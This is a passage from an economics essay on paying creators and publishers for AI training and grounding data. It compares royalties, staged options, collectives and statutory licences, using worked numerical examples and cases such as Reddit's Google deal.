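Usage payments have spread with grounding. Digiday's *WTF is AI ‘grounding’ licensing, and why do publishers say it matters* lists payment per use, per query and per crawl, as well as the shares of advertising revenue that Perplexity and ProRata offer. Gannett, which publishes USA Today, joined Perplexity's programme on those terms. Digiday gives no rates for any of these deals.

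Payment per crawl is risky for the publisher. AI systems sometimes fetch the same article thousands of times a day, according to a publishing executive quoted by Digiday. A developer that stored the article after the first visit would need to fetch it only once. A publisher paid per crawl would then lose nearly all its income from that article, even if it appeared in just as many answers.

Payments under Yahoo's licence from the Internet Licensing Collective depend on how much of the content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher, Guaglione reports. Using an article only to check a fact may earn the publisher less than other uses.

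### What counts as revenue

A percentage means little until the parties agree what it is a percentage of. The revenue from a stand-alone chatbot subscription is easy to identify. But suppose a company adds an AI assistant to a $20-a-month office subscription and leaves the price alone. The company could say the assistant earns nothing, and contributors could say it earns the full $20. A 10% royalty would be worth anything from nothing to $2 a month. A share of profit is even easier to dispute, because the buyer decides which costs to charge to the product. Louisiana charges its oil royalties on revenue for this reason, as Kong and colleagues explain.

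The buyer also holds the records. The Media Copilot notes that the AI platform owns the interface, the data and the relationship with the user. Some publishers have responded by asking for usage reports, live dashboards and logs of the prompts that led to their articles, according to Media and the Machine.

The best contract changes when the seller has to pay for an audit to see the buyer's income. In *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification*, Ball and Pekkarinen (2024) find that the seller does best with some cash upfront plus a royalty at a constant rate up to a cap. The seller audits only buyers whose reported income puts them below the cap, and those buyers have to make up any shortfall.

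Some real contracts combine a fixed payment with a capped royalty. In 2017 the medical device company Cardiva Medical bought a set of products for $100,000 plus 5% of net sales, with the royalties capped at $7.5 million. Ball and Pekkarinen predict higher caps where audits are cheaper, so better automatic records of use could make larger royalties practical.

A cap on royalties fits badly with heavy tails. It is almost the reverse of the threshold contract, which pays the seller only when revenue is high. With a half share in the example of the thousand works, a cap of $5,000 per work would cut the average royalty from $549.50 to $99.50, because nearly all the money comes from the ten hits. A seller might therefore do better to audit only the works that look like hits, but a contributor owed $50 can't afford to audit anything. An intermediary that represents thousands of contributors can,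 though they benefit only if it passes the money on.

### The burden on use

A royalty can also make some uses unprofitable. Suppose an answer that draws on a licensed article earns the developer 1 cent and costs it 0.7 cents in computing. After a lump-sum purchase, the developer makes 0.3 cents on the answer, so it uses the article. A 40% royalty on revenue takes 0.4 cents, leaving the developer with a loss of 0.1 cents. The developer will then leave the article out or find a free substitute, and the publisher earns nothing from a use that could have benefited both sides.

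A revenue share of *s* has the same effect on the developer's choices as dividing its running costs by 1 − *s*. With a 40% share, a developer that spends 0.7 cents on computing makes the same choices as if it spent 1.17 cents and kept all its revenue. If running costs were zero, the share would not change the developer's choices, because whatever maximizes revenue also maximizes 60% of it. A revenue share is therefore only a light burden on e-books and recorded songs, which cost almost nothing to copy. AI answers cost more to produce, so the burden is heavier, but it will shrink if computing gets cheaper.

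A fixed fee per use takes a larger share of revenue from low-value uses than from high-value ones. A fee of 0.4 cents takes 80% of the revenue from an answer that earns half a cent and 4% from one that earns 10 cents.

Many separate royalties make things worse. If ten sellers each ask for a seemingly modest 10% of revenue, the developer keeps nothing. Zhang and colleagues' model guards against this by capping the total rate, but the sellers then have to compete for shares under the cap.

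### Paying creators and displacing them

Another objection concerns creators whose work competes with the AI system. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' works alongside an AI generator trained on them, as the image libraries Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. The platform sets both prices. Creators who can't cover their costs leave and take their training data with them.

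Their formulas can be applied to an example with 100 consumers, whose tastes are spread evenly between the styles of two creators. A work by the stronger creator is worth $80 to a consumer whose taste it matches exactly, and a work by the weaker creator is worth $60. Either is worth up to $100 less to people with other tastes. An AI-generated work is worth $70 to everyone, because each person can prompt for exactly what they like. Creators keep half the revenue from their own sales, and the weaker one needs $400 to stay on the platform. The table compares a platform that pays nothing for training data with one that gives the creators half of its AI revenue, split equally.

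| | No payment for data | Half of AI revenue shared |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' works | $40 | $75 |
| Price of AI-generated works | $70 | $70 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 20 | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 40 | 5 |
| Customers of the AI generator | 40 | 95 |
| Weaker creator's income | $400 | $1,663 |
| Stronger creator's income | $800 | $1,850 |
| Platform's income | $4,000 | $3,513 |
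| Consumers' gain after paying | $1,000 | $13 |

The AI generator is equally good and costs the same in both columns; only the price of the creators' own works changes. A platform that pays nothing for data has to keep that price at $40, because at any higher price the weaker creator would earn less than $400 and leave with her data. Once she has a share of the AI revenue, she will stay even with no customers, so the platform can raise the price and move nearly everyone to the AI generator. If the generator improves until its works are worth as much as the stronger creator's, the stronger creator loses her remaining customers too.

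Both creators are much better off financially, and the total gain to everyone rises from $6,200 to about $7,040, but consumers lose almost all their earlier gains. Whether the outcome is bad for creators depends on whether they value an audience as well as an income.

The model compares a share with no payment, so it gives little reason to prefer a lump sum. A regular flat fee of $400 for staying on the platform would also let the platform raise the price. The form of the share does matter in one of Luo and colleagues' extensions. If the platform pays creators according to how much their data improves the AI, a displaced creator whose data adds little may not earn enough to stay.

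The result also depends on creators being able to take their data away. This is realistic when a licence is renewable or creators supply new work steadily, but much less so when a model has already trained on an archive and will keep what it learned. The platform would then have little reason to protect creators' sales even if it paid them nothing, so creators would not keep their customers by refusing payment. The economic model also does not describe developers that do not sell creators' works themselves, such as OpenAI, which does not set the price of a novel.

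## The case for paying in stages

Lump sums and royalties both commit the buyer and seller at the start, to an amount or a percentage. But a buyer learns a lot about a dataset by working with it, so the two sides can instead agree on a small payment now and leave the main decision until they know more.

If the buyer in the thousand-work example paid everyone $549.50 at the start, it would overpay by $449.50 for each of the 990 ordinary works. The ten people who made hits would each give up a work worth $100,000 for $549.50. Waiting until each work's value was known would avoid both mistakes.

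Waiting can also make an unprofitable deal profitable. Suppose the buyer has to spend $1,200 on cleaning and formatting each work before using it. The average work is worth only $1,099, so buying and cleaning every work loses money even if contributors charge nothing. But a buyer that can first test each work for $50 will clean only the hits. It gains $98,800 on each hit, an average of $988 per work tested, or $938 after paying for the test.

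### What makes an option valuable

An option lets its holder take the good outcomes and refuse the bad ones, so it is worth more when the outcome is less certain. Suppose a buyer has an option to buy a photo archive for $1,000 and will learn the archive's value before deciding. If everyone already knows that the archive is worth exactly $1,000, the option is worth nothing. If the archive has an even chance of being worth $2,000 or nothing, the buyer gains $1,000 half the time and otherwise doesn't buy, so the option is worth $500. If the archive has one chance in ten of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worthless, the option is worth $900. The archive's average value is $1,000 in all three cases.

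An option is worth more the longer it lasts, because the holder learns more about what the works are worth before having to decide. Suppose one year of testing would identify three of the ten hits and five years would identify nine. The right to buy any work at $50,000 is then worth $150 per work if it lasts one year and $450 if it lasts five. A contributor who agrees to a long option period or a free extension is therefore giving away something valuable.

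A lower fixed price also makes the option worth more to the buyer. If the buyer can identify all the hits, the right to buy is worth $990 per work at a fixed price of $1,000, $500 at $50,000, and nothing at $100,000.

Heavy tails make it hard for a contributor to set a safe price. In a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the works that exceed any given price are worth α/(α − 1) times that price on average. With an index of 1.5, this is three times the price, so a contributor who asks $10,000 will sell works worth $30,000 on average, and one who holds out for $100,000 will sell works worth $300,000. A higher price makes underselling rarer, but the average proportion lost in those sales stays the same.

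### Three deals with the same average

The table compares three contracts for the thousand works. Each pays contributors $549.50 on average. The table assumes that the buyer learns each work's value before deciding whether to buy. The last column gives the certainty equivalent for a contributor with $20,000 in savings and the logarithmic preferences used earlier.

| Contract | Ordinary work | Hit worth $100,000 | Hit worth $1 million | Certainty equivalent |
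|---|---|---|---|---|
| $539.50 now, option to buy at $1,000 | $539.50 | $1,539.50 | $1,539.50 | $549 |
| $49.50 now, option to buy at $50,000 | $49.50 | $50,049.50 | $50,049.50 | $302 |
| $54.50 now, plus half of all value above $1,000 | $54.50 | $49,554.50 | $499,554.50 | $305 |

The $1,000 option is almost a lump sum, because nearly all the money arrives at the start and the people who made hits get only $1,000 more than everyone else. The $50,000 option is close to a half share of revenue, and the cautious contributor values it at $302, the same as the half share. Staged contracts can therefore divide the money from a hit very differently.

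The $50,000 option and the threshold share look nearly identical unless someone misjudges the size of the hits. If hits are worth $1 million, the threshold share pays about ten times as much as the option. If they are worth only $40,000, the buyer lets the option lapse and the contributor has $49.50, while the threshold share pays $19,554.50. The option avoids a continuing audit of revenue, but the two sides have to guess the right price in advance.

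The options also waste $99,000 of value, because a buyer won't pay $1,000 for a work worth $100 and so leaves all 990 ordinary works unused. The threshold share avoids this loss because the buyer has a licence to every work from the start. An option contract could also avoid it if the early payment covered limited uses and the buyer paid the purchase price only for larger ones.

Who holds the option matters just as much. Suppose the buyer licenses every work for $59.50, and each contributor can later cancel the licence by paying $1,000. The makers of the hits would cancel and negotiate a new licence at half the value, or $50,000. They would end up with $49,059.50 each, and the average would again be $549.50. With an option at $1,000, a buyer gets nearly the whole value of the hits, while a contributor gets almost half. This assumes that the contributor finds out which works are hits and that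 the buyer really has to stop using a work when the licence ends.

### How people write these terms

Film producers have long bought the film rights to books in stages. A producer might pay a novelist $5,000 for an option, which is the exclusive right to buy the film rights for $200,000 within the next 18 months. The fee commonly counts towards the purchase price, and the producer can often extend the period by paying a second fee. If the producer does not buy in time, the novelist keeps the fees and can offer the book to someone else. Record labels and sports clubs hold similar options over a musician's next albums or a player's next seasons.

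Many film contracts set the purchase price of a novel's film rights as a percentage of the film's budget, with a minimum and a maximum. At 2.5%, with a minimum of $100,000 and a maximum of $400,000, the novelist receives $250,000 for a film with a $10 million budget. For a $60 million film, the maximum cuts the payment from $1.5 million to $400,000. The budget is a useful measure of the story's expected value because the producer sets it before filming and would not spend $60 million on a story it considered ordinary. The closest equivalent in AI would be the model's computing budget, but that reflects the developer's hopes for the whole dataset, not for any single work.

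A paid trial applies the same idea to a dataset. The buyer pays for a sample, tests it for a set period and then decides whether to license the rest. Jia and colleagues propose a "sandbox" in which developers train small models on samples and use the results to predict how much the full dataset would improve a large model. They note that researchers have studied such predictions mainly for certain kinds of data and tasks, and that running the tests for millions of datasets could be too expensive. When a few items hold most of a catalogue's value, a small sample will also usually miss them and make the whole catalogue look nearly worthless.

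A short licence lets the seller renegotiate the price sooner. The Associated Press agreed to a flat fee from OpenAI for two years, while News Corp signed for five. Quartz puts Axel Springer's three-year OpenAI deal at about $13 million a year. It also argues that publishers who signed in 2023 and 2024 knew far less than the buyers did about how badly the buyers needed their data, and that this gap is narrowing. If so, AP's two-year term was worth more than it looked, because AP could renegotiate sooner and with better information.

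An open renewal carries a risk for the buyer too. A developer that has built a product around one archive may face a much higher price two years later, and if it expects this, it will invest less in the product. The two sides can compromise by letting the price rise at renewal but capping it at, say, double the original price.

Price escalators raise the payment automatically when some event occurs. A developer could pay each contributor $400 now and another $400 if its AI revenue passes $1 billion. This protects contributors if the buyer grows more than anyone expected, and it relies on only one figure, which the company's auditors already check. But the makers of hits would get the same $800 as everyone else. Jia and colleagues found no sign of escalators tied to use, retraining or later revenue in the disclosed news contracts. Most terms are secret, though, and Axel Springer's reported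 extra payments for popular articles come close to one.

A most-favoured-buyer clause, which promises a buyer the lowest price the seller gives anyone, can shut out small developers. Suppose an archive has sold a licence for $1 million under such a clause and a start-up then offers $100,000. The archive will refuse, because accepting would oblige it to refund $900,000 to its first customer.

Sellers can ask for the reverse, a clause that raises their payment if the developer later pays a comparable publisher more. This makes signing early less risky, but it makes the developer less willing to pay later sellers more. If 20 publishers have the clause, paying a newcomer an extra $1 million costs the developer $21 million. Neither clause is worth much unless somebody can check the confidential prices in other deals.

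Some sellers take part of their payment in shares or in warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares later at a fixed price. The major record labels took shares in Spotify in its early years, when it needed their music and had little cash. Suppose a start-up gives a publisher warrants for 1,000 shares at $10 each. If the shares reach $50, the warrants are worth $40,000, and if the shares stay below $10, they are worth nothing. The publisher now holds the option, and the developer has no reason to avoid its articles, as it might if it owed a fee for each use. But the warrants' value depends on how the whole company does. A publisher whose archive turned out to be essential would get nothing from its warrants if the company failed for other reasons.

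All these terms cost money to negotiate and administer. IDC's *Data pricing for AI is being negotiated without a stable model* (2026) reports that most organisations prefer predictable costs to precise ones, so simple arrangements such as prepaid credits are becoming more common. It still advises them to avoid long commitments during pilots and to keep room to renegotiate. That advice is sensible for a company that signs a few large contracts. But with a thousand separate contributors, a $60 cost to draft and administer each option would exceed the $49.50 initial payment.

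### Reddit's attempt to change its price

Reddit, the discussion site, is the best-documented case of a seller trying to move from a flat fee to a price that follows value. In early 2024 it agreed to let Google train AI models on its posts for about $60 million a year. When it prepared to go public, it disclosed data contracts worth $203 million, with terms of two to three years. Quartz describes the $203 million as the total value of the contracts, but Jia and colleagues treat it as money already received and add that none of it went to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

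The short terms gave Reddit something like an option to reprice. In July 2025 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told investors that "every variable has changed since we signed those first deals" and that Reddit's collection of posts had become larger and more essential. That autumn, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Columbia Journalism Review, Reddit's executives were floating a "dynamic pricing" model that would pay the company more as AI answers relied on it more. They also wanted Google to encourage its users to post on Reddit, which would produce new material for later training.

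By July 2026 the Google deal was close to its end. The Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access for AI, and The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* adds that executives reportedly wanted the next deal priced by use. Data licensing had brought in $39 million in the first quarter, about 6% of Reddit's revenue (Quartz, 2026). Reddit's shares fell 21% in a day when it published its results on 30 July without a new agreement. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) attributes the fall to the missing deals, although analysts were also worried about user growth. Huffman declined to comment on the status of new agreements.

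Reddit's hesitation makes sense given how much it earns from advertising. Google's AI answers use Reddit's posts and reduce the number of people who click through to the site. In October, search referrals fell by more than a million a week on average, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Advertising brought in $847 million in the third quarter, while Google's fee comes to about $15 million a quarter, so a 2% fall in advertising revenue would cancel out the fee. According to Schwartz's *Reddit Stock Drops Over 33% After Declining Google Search Traffic* (2026), Huffman blamed Google's AI features for the lost traffic. Reddit could not say how much of the fall they caused, and it also mentioned lower search rankings for its machine-translated pages.

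The right to renegotiate helps only a seller that can credibly refuse to supply its data. Anyone can read most of Reddit without an account, so Google or another developer could keep collecting posts after a contract ended, though it would risk a lawsuit. Reddit plans to test a login-only version in one or more countries outside the United States. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) lists stopping AI companies from scraping Reddit's content as one of the aims. Reddit could also lose users and advertising because of the test.

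Other publishers are less able to refuse. The Next Web lists USA Today, Reuters, Politico, The Economist and People Inc. among those reconsidering their work with Google. A site can stop Google from training AI on its pages, but it may then appear lower in normal search results. The British competition authority has told Google to end this penalty, and Google is testing the change in Britain first.

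Dynamic pricing would spare Reddit a dispute over price at each renewal, but it needs a measure of how much AI answers depend on Reddit. Suppose Google paid $60 million a year when Reddit appeared in 5% of its answers, and another $12 million for each additional percentage point. Google would save $12 million a year by citing Reddit slightly less often, and only Google has the full record of what its system consulted.

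### What the buyer keeps after walking away

A film producer that lets an option lapse cannot make the film, but a developer that has trained a model on a book keeps most of the benefit even if it pays nothing more. "Once the data is in the model, it's in the soup," an industry executive told IDC. If the $50,000 option in the table allowed the buyer to train on the works before deciding whether to exercise it, the buyer would get the full value of every work for $49.50 and would never pay the $50,000. The average contributor's income would fall from $549.50 to $49.50.

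The damage is smaller if the buyer has to train on the work again for each new model. Suppose a hit's $100,000 of value comes from five successive models, at $20,000 each. After two models, $60,000 of value remains, so the buyer pays the $50,000 to exercise the option. After three, only $40,000 remains, so the buyer lets the option lapse, having already gained $60,000. The contract should therefore make the buyer decide before training the third model. Even this may fail if the buyer can train its next model on text written by the previous one, because the next model would then learn from the licensed work indirectly.

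A trial contract can limit these losses by allowing only small test models and requiring the buyer to delete them, but the contributor would need an outside inspector to know whether the buyer had complied. Staged payment is much easier to enforce for grounding, because the seller can shut off access to its current articles.

Sellers can also lose by waiting for renewal. Suppose a hit was worth $100,000 when the developer first licensed it, but by renewal another source offers 95% of the same benefit. The developer would now pay at most $5,000 to keep it, so a contributor who waited for a better price would have done worse than one who sold early. Textbooks and other material that many people could write face this risk. Old news faces less of it than one might expect, because few others recorded the same events.

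Scarcity might instead push prices up. Quartz cites the research group Epoch AI, which projects with 80% confidence that developers will have used all public human-written text by some point between 2026 and 2032. Sellers of new text would then gain much more from having waited than sellers of text that developers had already used.

Finally, someone has to inspect the data before anyone can decide whether to buy it. In a 1962 essay on invention, the economist Kenneth Arrow observed that buyers cannot know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for free. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, and the verification paradox that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe applies it to datasets.

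The paradox is weaker when looking at the data is different from using it. A developer whose editor reads a novel to judge its quality still needs permission to train a model on it. The paradox is a bigger problem for expert work. Suppose a tax specialist shows a developer 20 worked problems, and the developer finds in tests that the most useful ones show the specialist catching an earlier mistake. The developer can then pay other people to write thousands of examples of the same kind. The specialist still owns the 20 problems but has given away the idea, which was the valuable part.

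A description detailed enough to attract the right buyer may disclose so much that the buyer no longer needs the data, which Jia and colleagues list as an open problem. A neutral tester could run the buyer's small model on the data and report only a score, without revealing the examples. But a buyer who saw a high score for tax problems would still learn to commission more of them. The specialist could charge for the test, but would have to set the fee before knowing how much the result would reveal.

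## The case for paying through a collective

With lump sums, royalties or options, each contributor bargains alone. Contributors who license through a collective can share the income from the few works that become hits, and they can refuse a low price together. The collective can also pay people whose works earn too little to justify an individual contract.

### Sharing the luck

Suppose again that each work independently has a 1% chance of being a hit and that contributors receive half the value. A contributor alone gets $50,000 if her work is a hit and $50 if it is not. If 100 contributors agree to divide their royalties equally, the chance that the group has at least one hit is

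1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Each hit adds $499.50 to everyone's payment. About 37% of the time the group has no hits and everyone gets $50. Another 37% of the time it has one hit and everyone gets $549.50, and in the remaining cases everyone gets more than $1,000. The average payment is still $549.50, but contributors now bear much less risk. The table gives certainty equivalents for contributors with the logarithmic preferences used earlier.

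| Contributor's savings | Own half share | Equal share in a pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $117 | $505 |
| $20,000 | $302 | $544 |
| $1 million | $538 | $549 |

The contributor with $20,000 had good reason to accept a sure $400 when the alternative was a royalty worth $302 to her. That reason disappears if she can join a pool, because contributors who insure one another keep most of the gain that a buyer would otherwise make by insuring them.

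An equal division also needs less measurement, because the collective has to know how much the buyer earned from all the works together but not how much each work earned. Pooling does not protect members if the buyer's whole product fails, whereas with a lump sum they would already have been paid.

### When the tail is extremely heavy

The argument so far applies only to people who dislike risk. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that for some payoffs, pooling is better for anyone who prefers more money to less. The result covers Pareto payoffs with a tail index of 1 or below, which have an infinite mean. An equal share of a pool is then "stochastically larger" than one's own payoff, meaning it is more likely to exceed any given amount above the minimum. The paper is mainly about losses, such as those from earthquakes, where the same result makes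 pooling harmful.

Take two contributors whose works pay at least $100 each, with a tail index of 1. The chance that one contributor's own work pays more than *x* is 100/x. If they split the total equally, the chance that each gets more than *x* is

100/x + ½ × (100/x)² × ln(2x/100 − 1)

The second term is positive for every amount above $100, so sharing raises the chance of receiving more than any such amount. The chance of more than $200 rises from 50% to 64%, and the chance of more than $1,000 rises from 10% to 11.5%.

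Members of a pool share in everyone's successes but get only a fraction of each. In a pool of *n* people, a single success must be about *n* times as large to give a member the same amount, but any of the *n* people could produce it. Joining the pool therefore multiplies a member's chance of receiving a very large amount by about n^(1 − α), where α is the tail index. With 100 people, the chance becomes ten times as high if α is 0.5, and a tenth as high if α is 1.5.

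The theorem assumes that all contributors' payoffs have the same distribution, and that the payoffs are either independent or related so that a low payoff for one makes low payoffs for the others less likely. In AI, the payoffs are linked because they all depend on how well the buyer does. The result still holds if the buyer's success only scales every payoff by the same factor, because it holds at each level of success. Chen and colleagues also prove a version in which a payoff arrives only if some rare event occurs, which reasonably describes a hit. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) reviews later work that extends the result to some payoffs with different distributions.

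The assumption of an infinite mean is much harder to satisfy, because the buyer's profits cap what any work can pay. Pooling leaves the average payout unchanged, so when that average is finite, pooling cannot improve a member's chance of exceeding every amount. Part of the result still holds. If no work can pay more than $1 billion, a single success at the cap gives each of 100 members at least $10 million. The cap therefore doesn't affect their chance of exceeding any smaller amount, which is still higher than it would be alone. In return, they have less chance of the very largest payouts. With a cap of $1 million, this advantage is guaranteed only up to $10,000.

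*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) explains that averaging typically narrows the spread of payoffs when their mean is finite. In that case, the argument for pooling again rests on dislike of risk, which is reason enough for the freelance writer with $20,000 to join but gives a large publisher little reason to do so.

### Refusing a low price together

The large publisher might still join for a better price. Suppose ten newspapers cover the same event, and an AI company gains $10,000 from having any one of their reports. Losing one newspaper costs the company nothing because it has nine others, so no newspaper can demand much on its own. If all ten bargain together, the company could lose the whole $10,000, so the newspapers can reasonably ask for half of it. A single deal also saves time on both sides. The Reuters Institute describes the alternative as a few AI developers signing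 hundreds of thousands of separate deals.

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) argues that individual rights would fail even if those deals cost nothing to negotiate. In its model, an AI company wants the best answer to a user's question, and each creator's work is an imperfect guide to that answer. Each work contains the creator's own error, which shrinks with effort, and a trend or bias that creators share to different degrees. Original creators are those who hardly follow the trend. The company earns more when its answers are more accurate, and it offers each creator a price per unit of effort.

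Suppose each unit of an original writer's effort is worth $100 to the company. The first unit costs her $1 and each extra unit costs $1 more than the one before, so 100 units would be worthwhile. At a price of $50 per unit, she supplies 50. To get a 51st, the company would have to pay $51 for every unit, which would add $101 to its total payment for work worth $100. So the company stops at 50 units, half the worthwhile amount.

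Because a higher price applies to every unit, the company behaves as if effort cost twice what it really does. But with creators who follow the trend, it has a reason to stop cutting back. Their first few works are useful and the rest add little, so if they all do less, each remaining unit becomes more valuable. In a very large market made up only of such creators, effort falls to 79% of the best level. Original creators lose a larger share of the work that would have been worth paying for, even if their price per unit is no lower. Dai and colleagues call this gap the "originality penalty".

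An intermediary can fix this by paying the writer the full $100 a unit, so that she does all 100 units. On its own, this would leave the company paying $10,000 for work worth $10,000, with nothing left for itself or the intermediary's costs, so the contract adds fixed payments. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the intermediary costs nothing to run, the writer gives a fixed $2,500 back to the company. She makes $2,500 after the cost of her effort, twice the $1,250 she would make alone, and the company makes $2,500, the same as before.

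With many creators, the intermediary divides their joint gain according to weights. To calculate the weights, it imagines everyone's effort rising together from zero to the best level and adds up how much each creator's effort contributes along the way. A creator's weight is small if their work repeats what others have already supplied and large if nobody else could replace it.

An equal share has the opposite effect. In a second model, Dai and colleagues let the AI system improve over time. As it improves, trend-following creators rely on it more, and their works become more alike and less valuable. The company pays one price for everybody's work, so that price falls and may become too low to keep the original creators. A collective that paid the same for every work could lose them for a similar reason.

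The repair depends on strong assumptions, including that the intermediary knows each creator's costs, effort and originality, which is information that real buyers and sellers lack. Dai and colleagues present the design as a benchmark, not a finished policy. They leave open whether creators would join voluntarily and how the collective would set its price. Today it could base its price on what readers pay, but if AI companies become the main customers for new writing, there will be no outside price to copy. An American collective would probably also need an exemption from antitrust law, because it is usually illegal for sellers to agree on a price.

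### A price set by law

A statutory licence removes the bargaining, because anyone may use the works without asking if they pay a rate that a public authority sets. American law already uses this system for recorded music on internet radio. An organisation called SoundExchange collects the money and sends half to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured performers and 5% to the backing musicians, so the performers' share does not depend on what they negotiated with their label.

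*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, concludes that a statutory licence would usually be the best policy for AI training too. In the model, the value of an AI system depends on how many existing works it can use and on whether new works arrive fast enough to replace ageing ones. Royalties raise the price users pay but also fund new works. The table shows who gains each year under Peukert's main assumptions, in billions of dollars. The second column assumes a licensing market in which creators and AI companies have equal bargaining power.

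| | Statutory licence | Licensing market |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 96.7 | 54.9 |
| AI companies | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Creators, after the cost of new works | 0.003 | 32.2 |
| Cost of administration | −0.2 | −3.8 |
| Total | 98.8 | 84.6 |

Both yield more than letting AI companies use everything for free ($79.8 billion) or letting them do so unless the owner opts out ($73.9 billion). The opt-out rule yields the least of the four because it shrinks the data without funding anything new.

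Creators would have good reason to oppose Peukert's preferred policy. All but $3 million of their royalties of about $2.2 billion would go to covering the cost of the extra works, because the policy aims to keep new works coming at the lowest cost to users. People who have already written their books would have no claim, since paying them does not create more old books. A statutory licence with a higher rate could pay creators much more, but consumers would bear most of the cost.

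The study's premise has some support. Peukert cites four studies of stock photo platforms, which generally found that contributions fell by about a fifth after AI arrived or after a platform released its images for AI training. None of them shows why, so it is unclear how many photographers a royalty would bring back. Peukert calls the dollar figures stylised illustrations, not policy advice. The ranking also depends on cheap administration and real competition between AI companies. Without these, the best royalty could be close to zero. In the model, it is better to set the rate a little too high, because underfunding new works does more damage than overpaying slightly.

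The model treats creators as one group, so it cannot show how a collective should divide the money between a hit and 99 ordinary works.

### Collectives for AI

The most advanced voluntary scheme is the RSL Collective, a non-profit that grew out of Really Simple Licensing (RSL), the format for machine-readable licence terms. The format's backers launched both on 10 September 2025, according to the Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025). Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* reported that the group compared itself to ASCAP and BMI, which collect royalties for American songwriters. Under the format, a website's owner can ask for payment each time a bot visits, or only when an AI system uses the page to produce an answer.

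The RSL Collective is becoming the Internet Licensing Collective, which launched in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms (Schwartz, 2026, *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*). Yahoo, its first licensee, pays a single fee to use all the members' content in Scout, its AI search tool. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, would not tell Guaglione the amount, but said that the fee depends on revenue and that the percentage rises as revenue grows. A new company would therefore pay little at first, much as it would under a threshold share.

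The collective's payments depend on how the AI product uses and credits each publisher's content, so members do not receive equal shares. This rewards useful publishers but gives members little insurance, because a publisher whose articles never appear in an answer earns little or nothing.

Yahoo is also a weak test of the collective's bargaining power, because it publishes content itself and was one of the first companies to support the RSL format. A large AI company that would prefer not to pay will be a harder test. A report by Mather Economics, which analyses data for publishers, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. This forecast comes from a model based on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which has agreed to such a rate.

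India has considered making a collective compulsory. In December 2025 a government committee published a working paper proposing that AI developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, without copyright owners being able to refuse. Once developers started to earn money, they would pay a percentage of their global revenue at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A central non-profit body would collect the royalties and distribute them through organisations representing each type of work, and creators outside those organisations could register to be paid. The committee asked for public comments, and the plan would require a change to the Copyright Act. Nasscom, which represents Indian technology companies, dissented and asked for a right to train without payment unless owners opt out.

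### When the star leaves

An equal pool suits contributors who do not know how valuable their work is. A contributor who learns that her work is the hit would be better off outside the pool. In a pool of 100 with one hit, she receives $549.50 but could earn $50,000 alone. If she leaves, the other 99 get $50 each.

A contributor with $20,000 in savings would do as well alone as in the pool if her chance of a hit were about 2%, twice the average. So the pool loses anyone with good reason to think her work is much better than most, and each departure makes it less attractive to the rest. Chen and colleagues' theorem has the same weakness, because when members' prospects differ, it guarantees a gain only to the member with the worst prospects.

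The American baseball players' union sells group licences to makers of trading cards and video games. Each licence covers the names and pictures of all the players who sign up, unlike a contract in which one athlete sells a share of future income. The union pays every player the same amount for the same number of days on a major-league team, regardless of how much he adds to card sales.

Barry Bonds, then baseball's most famous hitter, withdrew from the players' group licensing agreement in 2003, the first player to do so in about 30 years. The video game *MVP Baseball 2005* replaced him on the San Francisco Giants with an invented player called Jon Dowd. Michael Jordan had taken back his licensing rights in the early 1990s, and many of that decade's basketball video games left him out.

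Both group licences survived. A video game needs hundreds of players, and Jordan could not replace them, so the other players still had something valuable to sell. Stars also shared only part of their income through the group licence, since they kept the money from individual deals with shoe companies and other sponsors. Pooling may work less well for AI data. In the example of the thousand works, the ten hits account for 91% of the value, and the buyer can use them without the other 990. If the makers of the hits left, the average payment to everyone else would fall from $549.50 to $50.

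Publishers can already do something similar. The RSL Collective was non-exclusive when Digiday reported that it had more than 50 partners, so a publisher could join and also sell its archive directly. People Inc., one of its first supporters, has its own contracts with OpenAI and Meta. Davies reported Condé Nast's separate deal with Meta less than three weeks after the new collective's launch. An AI company can sign deals with the few publishers it most wants and ignore the collective.

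A collective can try to keep its stars by paying them more. Suppose the pool of 100 divides half its money equally and half according to value. The star then gets about $25,275 and everyone else about $300. She still loses almost half of what she could earn alone, unless the collective can negotiate a much better price than she could. If the collective instead divides everything according to value and keeps 10% for its costs, it needs to raise her price by only 11% to match her solo earnings. But the other members would then get only $45 each and have no insurance. Dividing money by value also requires the collective to measure what each work is worth, which an equal division avoids.

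### Overheads and the right to refuse

The cost of running the collective also affects who stays. The contributor with $20,000 in savings would prefer the equal pool to her own royalty even if the collective kept 45% of the money. A contributor with $1 million would leave if the collective kept more than about 2%. In Peukert's example of a statutory licence, administration costs about 11% of the royalties, a share that a freelance writer could easily tolerate but a large publisher might not.

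Real costs could be higher. A typical song now has three times as many songwriters and publishers as it did 60 years ago, and about 13% of European books still in copyright have no owner that anyone can find. A statutory licence lets the developer use these books without finding the owners, but the collective still has to find them to pay them. Peukert also quotes the economist Ruth Towse's conclusion that collecting societies send relatively little to artists below the top few stars, so a collective that can reach every creator may still not change who gets most of the money.

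A compulsory licence stops stars from leaving the collective by taking away every owner's right to refuse. A novelist who does not want an AI company to train on her books at any price would have to accept the official rate, and so would an author whose book turned out to be a hit. Much of the gain in Peukert's model comes from removing this right, because developers get access to every work. Letting owners opt out would restore their control, but the evidence Peukert cites suggests that a few owners, such as stock photo websites, account for most of the works withdrawn.

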